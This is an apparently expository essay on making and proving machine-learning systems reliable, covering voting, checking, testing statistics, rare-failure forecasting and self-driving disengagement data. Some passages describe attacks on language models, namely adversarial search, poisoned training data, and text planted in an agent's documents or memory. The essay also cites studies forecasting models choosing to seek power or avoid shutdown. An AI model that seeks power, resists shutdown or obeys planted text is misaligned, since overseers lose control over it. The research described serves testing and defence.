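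In experiments with three collections of images, error fell faster than a power law over the range tested. A model already trained on other images did as well with a selected 10% of one small collection as with all of it. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, most methods of ranking images for selection worked poorly, and even with the good ones, only about 20% of the images could be discarded without reducing accuracy. These results show that error can fall faster than a power law, but they cover too small a range to show an exponential decline over several nines.

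Label noise limits how much a learner can gain by choosing its own training examples. According to *Neural Active Learning with Performance Guarantees* (2021), such learners do no better than the usual 1/√n rate when the labels are noisy, and achieve a fast rate only if there is almost no noise. *Beating the Minimax Rate of Active Learning with Prior Knowledge* (2013) notes that choosing examples cannot exponentially reduce the number of labels needed for data in general, except under one particular noise condition.

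For language models, discarding data may even do harm. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens of web text and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. Small models did better when trained on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best when trained on the unfiltered text, after enough passes over it. Adding documents with their words in random order also improved the 330-million-parameter model.

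These findings don't contradict those of Sorscher and colleagues, who counted how many examples a network trains on. Mohri and colleagues asked how much a model can learn from a fixed pool of data with unlimited compute. They estimate that training on 240 trillion tokens of unfiltered web text might start to outperform training on a standard filtered version at about 10^30 operations. Selecting data can therefore save compute, but it discards information that a model could use when the supply of text is the limit.

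### Training on discovered failures

Developers can also use a model's failures to choose what to train it on next. They run the model, collect outputs that people or other programs judge to be wrong, write correct answers, and train the model on these corrections along with ordinary examples. Pan and colleagues count such retraining as a repair, so researchers can study the process as a form of reliability growth.

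As the model improves, however, it produces fewer failures to learn from. Suppose each round of retraining needs 1,000 failures and halves the failure rate. A model that fails once in 100 outputs needs about 100,000 outputs to produce them. After seven rounds it fails once in 12,800 outputs, so the next round needs about 12.8 million. The failure rate is roughly 1,000 divided by the total number of outputs so far. Each halving takes twice as many outputs as the last, as it does under the Musa–Okumoto model.

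Redwood Research's text generator already had this problem in 2022. At the 99.997% reliability that Vance reported, it failed about once in 33,000 outputs, so collecting 1,000 failures by ordinary sampling would take 33 million outputs. A reviewer would also have to recognise the failures. If the reviewer wrongly rejected one good output in 1,000, they would reject 33,000 good outputs along with the 1,000 real failures, and training on all the rejections would mostly teach the model to avoid good answers.

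Adversarial search makes failures more common in testing by looking for inputs on which the model goes wrong. People can write trick questions, or a program can alter inputs step by step and keep the changes that bring the model closer to failing. If one attempt in 100 makes the model fail, collecting 1,000 failures takes 100,000 attempts instead of 33 million. Pan and colleagues compare this to accelerated testing, in which engineers stress a machine unusually hard so that it breaks sooner. For an AI system, the stress may be reworded questions, injected errors or misleading content in the material it reads.

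Such a search finds only the failures its methods can reach. If all 1,000 failures come from the same trick, retraining may stop that trick and leave other failures as frequent as before. Like software tests that don't imitate customers, the search also doesn't measure the failure rate in ordinary use.

Developers can use synthetic data when they know what kind of example is missing. In Michaud and colleagues' model, if learning a skill takes 1,000 examples that use it, and only one in a million ordinary examples does, then learning it takes a billion ordinary examples. A developer who knows about the skill could instead write or generate the 1,000 examples. Like setting the payroll computer's clock to 29 February, this works only if somebody suspects the problem. The generated answers also have to be right, or the model will learn the mistakes in them.

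Some AI systems now make lasting changes to their own parameters based on their experience in use. Pan and colleagues recommend that engineers treat every such change as a repair and test the system again before relying on it. Learning during use shortens the time between a failure and its correction, but it doesn't make rare failures any more frequent.

### Inputs chosen to cause failures

An attacker can search for rare inputs that make a model fail. If a model fails on one input in a million, an attacker who tries a million random inputs has a 63% chance of finding at least one failure. Reducing the failure rate tenfold lowers this chance to about 10%, but an attacker who makes ten times as many attempts raises it back to 63%.

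The defender needs much more compute if the failure rate follows a power law in training compute. With an exponent of 0.3, each tenfold cut in the failure rate takes about 2,150 times as much training compute, while the attacker needs only ten times as many attempts. Attackers who learn from each attempt need fewer. Limiting how often a user may try, or monitoring for repeated attempts, can therefore take far fewer resources than getting the same protection from training alone.

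This calculation assumes that the attacker draws from the same inputs as ordinary users. Real attackers can make inputs that hardly ever occur in ordinary use, and the average learning curve gives no information about the failure rate on those inputs. Even the exponential results offer only partial protection. Once the learner in Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues' theorem has every score on the correct side of zero, it correctly classifies any input that ordinary use might produce, but the guarantee doesn't cover other inputs, such as a photograph that somebody has altered on purpose.

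Larger models are better protected against some kinds of bad training data. When Mohri and colleagues mixed documents of random letters into their training sample, the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did clearly worse, but the harm shrank as models grew. They noted that somebody could still construct harmful training data, such as false statements written to look exactly like good text. Pan and colleagues cite work from 2025 showing that attackers can also steer an AI agent without changing its training data, by planting text in the documents it searches or in the memory it keeps between tasks.

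Adversarial search can also reduce these failures if developers train on the attacks they find. As they fix more attacks, new ones become harder to find with the same method, so examples become scarce again. An attacker with a new method can still find failures that the old method missed, much as a new tester quickly finds bugs in a "tested" program.

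## Lowering error by repetition, voting and checking

Training makes each answer less likely to be wrong. Developers can also reduce errors without more training by asking a model the same question many times, taking a vote among several models, or checking each answer before using it. In theory, these methods can lower the error rate much faster than training does.

### The majority-vote bound

Suppose a system answers each yes-or-no question correctly with probability p above one half, and its errors are independent from one run to the next. If p is 2/3, the majority answer is right 74% of the time with three runs and 79% with five.

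A majority of k runs can be wrong only if the share of correct runs falls from its expected value, p, to one half or less. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how likely this is:

probability of error ≤ e^(−2k(p − 1/2)²).

With p = 2/3, the gap between p and one half is 1/6, and twice its square is 1/18, so the bound is e^(−k/18). This reaches one in a million when k is 18 × 13.8, or about 250 runs. The bound slightly overestimates the runs needed, and about 190 are enough. Each further nine of reliability takes about 41 more runs, however many nines the system already has. This is the log(1/δ) scaling from the exchange on Karnofsky's post.

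The number of runs needed depends heavily on p. For one error in a million, the bound gives 44 runs at 90% accuracy and about 69,000 at 51%.

### When the majority is wrong

The bound requires p to be above one half on every question, and average accuracy doesn't show whether it is. A model with an average accuracy of 67% may answer each question correctly in two runs out of three. Or it may get two-thirds of the questions right every time and the rest wrong every time, in which case voting doesn't improve its accuracy.

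Suppose a model answering yes-or-no questions has an 80% chance of being right on 99% of the questions, but only a 30% chance on the other 1%. A single run is wrong about 20% of the time. A majority vote of 25 runs is wrong only 1% of the time, a gain of more than one nine. Further runs hardly help, because the majority answer is usually wrong on the difficult 1% of questions. Voting raises the error rate on those questions from 70% to 98%. In general, if the system is wrong more often than right on a share c of its inputs, voting drives the error towards c instead of zero.

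The right answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are split among many different answers. Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *When More Sampling Hurts* that, as the number of votes grows, the accuracy of voting approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

### Repeated answers from one model

Voting among a language model's own answers has reduced errors, but by much less than the bound might suggest. In an early example cited in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a vote over 40 answers raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. This removed about 40% of the errors, far short of the 90% needed to gain one nine.

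Bay and Yearick analysed published records in which models had attempted each problem hundreds or thousands of times.

| Model and problems | Single answers that are right | Accuracy at which voting levels off | Problems with at least one right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, school mathematics | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama-3-70B, school mathematics | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, competition mathematics | 27% | 45% | 88% |

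The smallest model's accuracy levelled off after about 64 answers per problem. It got only 20% of the problems right more than half the time, so most of its 45% accuracy with voting came from problems where the right answer got the most votes but not a majority.

These models are old or small. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested eight newer ones with up to 32 billion parameters and collected eight answers to each problem. Voting removed about a quarter of the errors on competition mathematics. On four other tests, it removed 16% of the errors for models that reason step by step before answering and 9% for models that don't.

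Two of the models could work with or without step-by-step reasoning, so Althoubi could measure the effect of reasoning alone. Reasoning reduced the share of problems that a model usually got wrong from 37% to 14%, on average. But when a model gave two wrong answers to the same problem, they were more likely to match if it had reasoned first. On competition mathematics, the smaller model's wrong answers matched 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without it. The match rate was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, though many of the individual differences were within the margin of error. Matching wrong answers are harder to outvote, but a model that reasons also has fewer problems on which this matters. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and on competition mathematics voting removed about the same share of errors with reasoning as without it.

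Althoubi tried giving more weight to answers in which the model seemed confident, but none of the 280 combinations of method, model and test reliably beat a plain vote. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, calculated that small models would be more accurate in all 12 cases tested if they voted only on the questions where voting helped, rather than on every question. Picking those questions perfectly requires knowing the answers, so this is an upper limit on what such a method could gain.

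### Programs that fail together

Running an ordinary program again usually produces the same mistake, so voting requires several different programs. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification without communicating, and the system uses the majority output. This works well if the programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar signals whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

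Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two of these inputs, eight programs failed. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everybody, or that testing may remove unusual mistakes more easily than common ones.

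They concluded only that the benefits of voting may be smaller than the theory predicts. The experiment used one short program, and most of the students had little professional experience.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. Of 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the million inputs. If they had failed independently, the expected number would have been 115. Many of the agents made the same mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which is sometimes different.

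Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 in a million for a single program to 131 for a vote of three. If the programs had failed independently, a vote of three would have averaged less than one failure in a million. Much of the benefit came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Discarding that program would have lowered the single-program average to 173.

Experiments like these can show that programs fail together, but they can't show that very reliable programs fail independently, as Butler and Finelli explained in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If three programs each failed once in a million runs, and did so independently, two or more would fail together only about three times in a trillion runs, and engineers could claim an extremely low failure rate after moderate testing.

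But if each program fails once in 100,000 hours, independence would imply a joint failure about once in three billion hours, while the true figure might be once in ten million. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure at either rate, so it couldn't distinguish between the two. To rule out the higher rate, engineers would have to test for as long as it takes to measure the whole voting system's failure rate directly, and they assumed independence to avoid such long tests.

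### How often different models make the same mistake

Different language models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

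Statisticians can convert such correlations into an effective number of independent votes. If n voters' errors have an average correlation of ρ (rho), their votes are worth about

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. However many voters there are, this can't exceed 1/ρ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On two similar tests, the best single model beat the panel. Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer, and many questions were ones on which people disagreed, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

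A panel of models is sometimes more accurate than its best member. In *SynthAVE* (2026), this was true of a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt, even though it was worth only 2.6 independent votes. Errors were more strongly correlated within a family of models than between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. In contrast, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the right answer often lost the vote.

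Even a perfect method of choosing among several models' answers fails when all of them are wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often this happens with 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed on 5.2% of competition mathematics problems, 7.9% of programming problems and 12.7% of science questions without multiple-choice options. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also count as a failure by all 67 models. If these figures are roughly right, no vote among these models could reach 99% accuracy on any of the three tests.

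### Checking answers

Many problems have answers that are easier to check than to find. With a perfect checker, a model needs only one right answer in many attempts, and the right answer doesn't have to be the most common. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, the chance that n attempts all fail is 0.9^n, so every 22 additional attempts cut the failure rate about tenfold.

This exponential decline applies to one problem at a time. Bay and Yearick showed that if problems vary widely in difficulty, the share still unsolved after n attempts can fall only as a power of n. The same mathematics applies to software faults of unequal size.

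Most checkers also miss some errors. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and a share m of the wrong ones, and a model that is right with probability p keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer. The accepted answer is then wrong with probability

m(1 − p)/(p + m(1 − p)).

If m is 1% and the model is right half the time, about 1% of accepted answers are wrong. If the model is right only once in 100 attempts, about half of accepted answers are wrong. Allowing more attempts doesn't change these figures, but a better checker lowers them, as does adding a second checker that catches errors the first one misses.

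Software tests miss rare faults. The worst program in Ron and colleagues' experiment failed about 1% of the time, and a program with that failure rate has a one-in-eight chance of passing 200 random tests. Tests that programmers wrote for real projects have the same weakness, since incorrect SWE-bench patches passed them.

Proof assistants, programs that check every step of a mathematical proof, miss very few invalid steps. However, they can't check whether the formal statement of a theorem means what its author intended, and they only work for problems that somebody can state formally. As Bay and Yearick point out, most tasks have no reliable checker.

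A second language model can check almost anything, but it tends to accept mistakes it would make itself. Kim and colleagues measured this by using one model's answers to grade other models' answers. The grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. It also marked right answers as wrong when its own answer was wrong.

### Declining to answer

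A system can also avoid errors by giving no answer when its confidence is low. Knight and Leveson describe two early examples. On the Airbus A310, two different programs control the wing flaps and slats. If their outputs differ by too much, the system disconnects and the aircraft relies on backup procedures to land safely. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, signals turn red if two programs produce different outputs.

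The error rate can again fall exponentially with more runs if the system can refuse to answer when too few runs agree. The model described earlier is right in 80% of runs on most questions but in only 30% on the difficult 1%. Suppose it runs 1,000 times on each question and answers only if at least 75% of the runs agree. On ordinary questions about 80% agree on the right answer, and on difficult ones about 70% agree on the wrong one. The system therefore refuses nearly all the difficult questions and few others, and it gives a wrong answer to about three questions in a million. More runs would lower this rate further, because they make it easier to tell 70% agreement from 80%.

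Repetition lowers error only if the model is less consistent when it is wrong. If it gave the same wrong answer every time to one question in 1,000, repetition could not bring its error rate below 0.1%. Real models do make such errors. Tan and colleagues (2025), cited by Althoubi, collected 15 answers to each question and tried to detect errors from disagreement among them. The method worked well when the answers varied, but did worse than chance when a model repeated the same mistake in all 15.

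Agreement among different models is also a weaker sign of accuracy than it seems. In Kohli's main test, all nine models agreed on about a third of the questions. If their errors had been independent, they would have been right on 99.99% of these, but they were right on 90.9%. A system that answered only when all nine agreed would have left about two-thirds of the questions unanswered and been wrong on one in eleven of those it answered.

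Somebody usually has to deal with the difficult cases that a system declines. If the system passes 1% of cases to a person who gets one in 100 of them wrong, those mistakes alone cause one failure per 10,000 cases, however reliable the system is on the other 99%. The person's error rate may well be higher than 1%, because cases that are difficult for the system are often difficult for people too.

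## How much testing it takes to show that a failure rate is low

Voting, checking and refusing difficult cases can all lower a failure rate, but the developer still has to find out how low it is. A program with no faults never fails in 1,000 hours of testing, but one that fails on average once in 100,000 hours also has a 99% chance of finishing the test without a failure. Testers can't tell the two apart from 1,000 hours without a failure, although the second program is far too unreliable to fly an airliner.

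### Three divided by the failure rate

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. It gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need a test that a system with a rate of p or more would pass at most 5% of the time. Setting e^(−pn) to 0.05 gives

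n = ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p.

If a system completes 3,000 trials without a failure, we can claim with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 trials. The 95% means that a system with a higher failure rate would have had at least a 95% chance of failing during the test. It doesn't mean that the claim has a 95% probability of being true, because that also depends on how plausible the claim was before the test.

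To show that flight-control software meets its requirement of one failure per billion hours, testers need three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years for one copy of the program. Ten thousand copies running day and night would need 34 years. Showing that a self-driving car has less than one fatal crash per 100 million miles takes 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A test fleet of 100 cars that each drive 100,000 miles a year would need 30 years. A million customers' cars that each drive 10,000 miles a year would cover the distance in 11 days, but the customers would be taking the risk before the crash rate had been shown to be low.

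Each additional nine of reliability takes ten times as much testing to demonstrate, however the developers achieved it. Even if a team adds a nine every year with the same amount of work, the testing needed to demonstrate it soon exceeds any fixed budget.

A system that only just meets the requirement, with a true failure rate of exactly p, will also pass the test only 5% of the time. A system ten times better passes 74% of the time, and one a hundred times better passes 97% of the time. Testers can allow some failures if they test for longer. Supporting the same claim takes about 4.7/p trials if they allow one failure, and 6.3/p if they allow two. Butler and Finelli describe a test that a system passes if it has fewer than three failures in about 8.2 billion hours, which would take 93 years with 10,000 copies running at once. A system that fails once in 10 billion hours would pass 95% of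 the time, and one that fails once in a billion hours would pass only about 1% of the time.

They found one exception, for systems that receive few inputs and can process each one quickly in testing. Suppose the requirement is a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in ten hours, and each test takes a tenth of a second. For a program that just meets the requirement, the average wait for a failure in testing would be 1.14 million years if the system handles ten inputs a second in use, 32 years if it handles one an hour, and 16 days if it handles one a month. But engineers can't choose how often an aircraft's controls need adjusting. Slower systems also tend to do more calculation for each input, and somebody has to determine whether each answer was right.

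### Growth models and other evidence

Reliability growth models seem to avoid the need for so much testing, because they extrapolate from failures that programmers have already repaired. Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. In the first, the probability of failure on each input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed bugs, and on the fitted line each repair divided the rate by about four. Butler and Finelli generously assumed that this trend would continue until the chance of failure during a ten-hour flight was one in a billion. At ten inputs a second, that is about 2.8 failures per million billion inputs.

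On this line, the program meets the requirement after 23 repairs. But programmers can repair a fault only after it has caused a failure, and the 23rd fault causes a failure on about one in 100 trillion inputs. That failure would take an average of 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

A failure-free test for the same requirement would take 3.4 million years. For the first program, the growth model cuts this by a factor of seven or eight, even counting the time to find the earlier faults, but the testing would still take far too long.

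Growth models also can't show whether the latest repair worked. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied eight growth models to 51 months of Waymo's reports of disengagements, when a human driver took over from the software. The models' forecasts differed at first, but most came close together after the researchers corrected each model for its past errors. The best estimate was a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. The researchers recommended such forecasts for planning tests, but not for deciding whether a car is safe. The newest update could make the car much worse, and the forecast wouldn't change until the next failure.

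Disengagements are an uncertain measure of safety because human drivers sometimes take over when there is no danger and sometimes miss a danger that passes without harm. Drivers may also pay less attention as the software improves.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined the limits of several kinds of evidence, starting with testing. Suppose an engineer has no idea of a program's failure rate λ and treats all values as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the probability that the program runs for another s hours without one is

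∫ e^(−λ(t+s)) dλ / ∫ e^(−λt) dλ = t/(t + s).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. It must run for 10 billion hours without failing before its chance of failing on a ten-hour flight drops to one in a billion.

Other evidence has the same problem because it also depends on measuring very low failure rates. Good engineering practice makes faults less likely, but showing that a method reliably produces programs that fail once in a billion hours would require measuring the failure rates of such programs. Measuring how often several versions of a program fail together takes just as long. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining several kinds of evidence can support stronger claims than any one kind alone, but not claims as strong as one failure in a billion hours.

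### Starting from a prior belief

The 3/p rule uses only the test results, whereas Bayesian inference can also use other evidence. An assessor gives a probability to each possible failure rate before testing, then revises these probabilities using the results. But few people can justify a probability for every possible rate, and when a test has no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the initial probabilities.

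In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor makes only one or two statements, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is below this level". The method then uses whichever set of probabilities consistent with those statements gives the least favourable result.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much testing would show that a self-driving car is at least as safe as a human driver. It takes the human rate to be 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the American figure for 2013. The car's makers aim to make it a hundred times safer than a human driver, and before road testing the assessor is 90% confident that they have succeeded. The assessor does not specify how dangerous the car would be if they have not.

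In the least favourable case, there is a 90% chance that the car only just meets the goal and a 10% chance that it is very slightly more dangerous than a human driver. Testing would soon reveal a very dangerous car, but it takes longest to rule out one that is only slightly worse than a human driver.

The odds that the car is safe enough therefore start at 9 to 1, and they must reach 19 to 1 for a probability of 95%. Driving n miles without a death multiplies the odds by e^(n(p − ε)), where p is the human rate and ε (epsilon) is the makers' goal. Raising the odds from 9 to 19 takes about 69 million miles, compared with 275 million under the 3/p rule. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, the odds must rise 171-fold from 1 to 9, which takes 476 million miles. An assessor who starts with even odds needs about 273 million, almost the same as under the 3/p rule.

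After a single death, an assessor with 90% initial confidence needs far more miles, about 1.6 billion in total by the same method. The least favourable assumption is now that a car that meets the goal would be nearly perfect, limited only by rare mechanical failures. Under that assumption, a death is much more likely to have come from a car that doesn't meet the goal.

Most of the reduction from 275 million to 69 million miles depends on the initial 90%, so the assessor has to justify that figure without road tests. Zhao and colleagues suggested that it could come from a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop. The system would use no machine learning, so engineers could verify it by conventional methods. They acknowledged that more research is needed on how to support such strong beliefs. On these assumptions, no amount of failure-free driving can show that the car is better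 than its makers' goal.

The method is more practical for modest requirements. Suppose a farm vehicle is allowed to fail once in 1,000 miles, and its makers are 90% confident that it fails at most once in 10,000 miles. The same formula then requires about 830 miles without a failure, compared with 3,000 miles under the 3/p rule.

These figures all assume that failures are independent, but a car caught in a storm may make several mistakes in a row. If failures come in bursts of ten, the bursts are a tenth as frequent as the failures, so a test needs about 30/p miles instead of 3/p. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allowed for an assessor who doubts independence. They found that a long run without failures eventually lowers the assessor's confidence unless it was high enough at the start. If each trial tends to have the same result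 as the one before, an unreliable system could succeed throughout the test and then start failing. In some cases, a record with a few failures gave more confidence than a perfect one.

### Evidence from an earlier version

Developers usually update a system before tests this long can finish. They can then discard the earlier evidence and start again, or try to show that it still applies to the new version.

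Zhao and colleagues calculated how the required mileage depends on the assessor's confidence that the new version is no more dangerous than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, as the earlier example requires. The new version then needs the following mileage to support the same claim that it is at least as safe as a human driver.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
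|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

Even a 1% doubt about an update therefore requires further testing more than a quarter as long as the original test. A company that updated its cars every month would have to drive about 19 million miles a month to keep showing that their failure rate is low, even if it could justify 99% confidence in each update.

If the assessor is 80% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs more miles of testing than the old one did. It needs more despite the extra evidence because the assessor was 90% confident in the old version's design on its own merits, but knows only that the new one is probably no worse. If the backup system and other reasons for the original 90% also apply to the new version, testing it from scratch takes only 69 million miles.

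More driving by the old version can eventually increase the mileage the new one needs. An extremely long clean record suggests the old version was nearly perfect, and the better the old version was, the easier it is for the new one to be worse. The same calculations apply to an unchanged car moved to a new city.

Simulations and regression tests can provide evidence that an update is no worse, but the 3/p rule limits these too. If a new model passes 10,000 regression tests, its developer can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about one in 3,300 similar cases, which is far from enough to rule out one extra death per 100 million miles.

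### Forecasting failures before they happen

So far, each trial has counted only as a success or a failure. With a language model, developers can often measure how close a trial came to failing. The model's replies are partly random, so a query that gets a harmless reply today may get a harmful one tomorrow. If developers know the probability of a harmful reply to each query, they can compare queries even when none has caused a failure yet.

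*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used these probabilities to predict the highest probability, p, in a much larger set of queries. It found that −log p falls roughly as a power of the number of queries. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 10^8 chance of getting a harmful reply, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10^4 chance. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in queries, so the worst of 10,000 should have a 1 in 100 chance and the worst of 100,000 a 1 in 10 chance.

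To make a forecast, they score each query as −log(−log p) and take the ten highest scores. They plot each of these against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, fit a straight line to the ten points, and extend it to rarer queries.

They tested the method on several Claude models with queries that sought dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the actual probability for the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual probability in 72% of cases, and in 86% of cases when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. By comparison, if 900 queries produce no failures, the 3/p rule only shows that fewer than one in 300 fail.

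The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The average error over all settings was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so if 72% of the forecasts were within one power of ten, the rest must have been wrong by at least three and a half powers of ten on average. Most of these larger errors were in forecasts of very small probabilities.

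Most of these tests used the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating a reply. In a smaller test with whole replies, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would produce a harmful reply more than half the time. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model given instructions for different jobs would choose to seek power or avoid being shut down in multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

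If even one query produces a harmful reply once in a million attempts, ordinary sampling needs millions of attempts to measure that rate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, in which researchers steer the model towards harmful replies and then correct for the steering. A reply that the steered model gives 1,000 times as often as the original model does counts as a thousandth of a reply. This gives a better estimate for a known query, but researchers still have to extrapolate to forecast the worst of many unseen queries.

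That extrapolation can go wrong if actual use includes a rare kind of query that the test lacks. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test with a million prompts would probably include no such prompts, but ten billion prompts in use would include about a hundred. If ordinary prompts provide no information about how the model handles the rare ones, a forecast based on ordinary prompts can't predict these failures. Jones and colleagues did not test this situation, because they drew the test queries and the larger set from the same source and made the larger set at most a thousand times bigger.

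In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) took real users' prompts that had been marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. For all eleven models they tested, the forecast underestimated the highest probability.

To solve this, they changed the model so that the forecast would be right. At each step of training, they randomly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a larger set that represented actual use. They made a forecast from the first, measured its error on the second, and adjusted the model to reduce the error. Making the model more likely to fail on ordinary inputs can also improve the forecast, so they blocked adjustments that would make the model riskier. When they used a fixed split without this safeguard, the forecasts improved, but the highest probability of failure on new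 inputs rose from about 11% to over 50%.

In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret. About one prompt in 300 was a specially designed attack, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared error of the forecast about 60-fold, so a typical error became nearly eight times smaller. Training the model only to keep the password secret made it just as safe but reduced the squared error less than sixfold. In a second experiment, a program had to cross a grid with occasional traps. Training reduced the squared error 14-fold there, about as much as ordinary training for better performance did.

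The gain was smaller on toxic prompts from real users. In the first attempts, training ruined the model's replies. A gentler method kept the replies normal and reduced the squared error 3.2-fold, so a typical error shrank by a little under half.

Schwarzer and Niekum also checked whether the password model had just learned to leak the password later in its reply, where the training measure would miss it. In 8,064 longer replies, the original model leaked the password 388 times and the trained model never did. By the 3/p rule, this shows that the trained model leaks it in fewer than about one in 2,700 replies to prompts like those.

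The largest model that Schwarzer and Niekum trained had 8 billion parameters, and they tested it only on kinds of input that the training had included. The training sets contained the rare attacks and traps even when the small test sets did not. If developers have never collected a kind of dangerous input, the training sets will lack it too, and the forecast can still be far too low.

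## What self-driving cars show

Self-driving cars have probably the longest public record of a learning system that engineers kept repairing while it was in use. Since 2014, California has let companies test these cars on public roads with a person in the driver's seat. Each company must report any collision within ten days and file a yearly list of disengagements, which are the times when automated driving ended and the person took over. Companies also report their monthly mileage, so researchers can calculate a failure rate.

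### What a disengagement measures

The car can end automated driving when it detects a problem, or the driver can take over when the car has detected nothing. When drivers take over depends on their judgement and on the company's instructions. A company that tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy will report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, even if the two cars drive equally well. Merkel (2018), in *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events*, warned that if regulators approved cars based on disengagement counts, companies might tell their drivers not to intervene in marginal cases. Zhao and colleagues also worried that companies would try to improve the figure instead of safety.

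Driving conditions also affect the disengagement rate. Merkel thought it likely that companies begin testing in easy conditions and later add bad weather, heavier traffic and poorer roads. The rate can then rise even while the software is improving.

Crashes per mile are closer to what the public cares about, but test cars have few crashes, and other drivers cause many of them. Merkel cites an analysis of Waymo's crashes up to 2017 in which the total grew in proportion to the distance driven, so the crash rate showed no improvement even though disengagements became much rarer over the same years. Merkel's explanation is that the test drivers' interventions had probably prevented many crashes, and that the car could not have avoided some of the others.

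### Which curve the disengagements follow

Merkel fitted two growth models to the reports up to the end of 2017. By then, Waymo had driven about 1.4 million miles in California, and General Motors' Cruise about 141,000. One model was Musa and Okumoto's, in which the failure rate eventually falls as 1/t, where t is the distance driven. The other was the Gompertz curve, in which the failure rate starts low, rises, and eventually falls exponentially.

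The Musa–Okumoto curve typically missed the running total of disengagements by about 2.5 for each company. The Gompertz curve missed it by 5.7 for Waymo and 7.6 for Cruise. The Gompertz curve's slow start may explain its poor fit, so this is only weak evidence against an exponential decline.

Merkel then fitted the Musa–Okumoto model to the first two-thirds of the months and used it to predict the rest. The model predicted too few disengagements for Waymo and too many for Cruise, though he judged both forecasts broadly consistent with what happened. His software could not find a plausible Gompertz curve for the shorter records.

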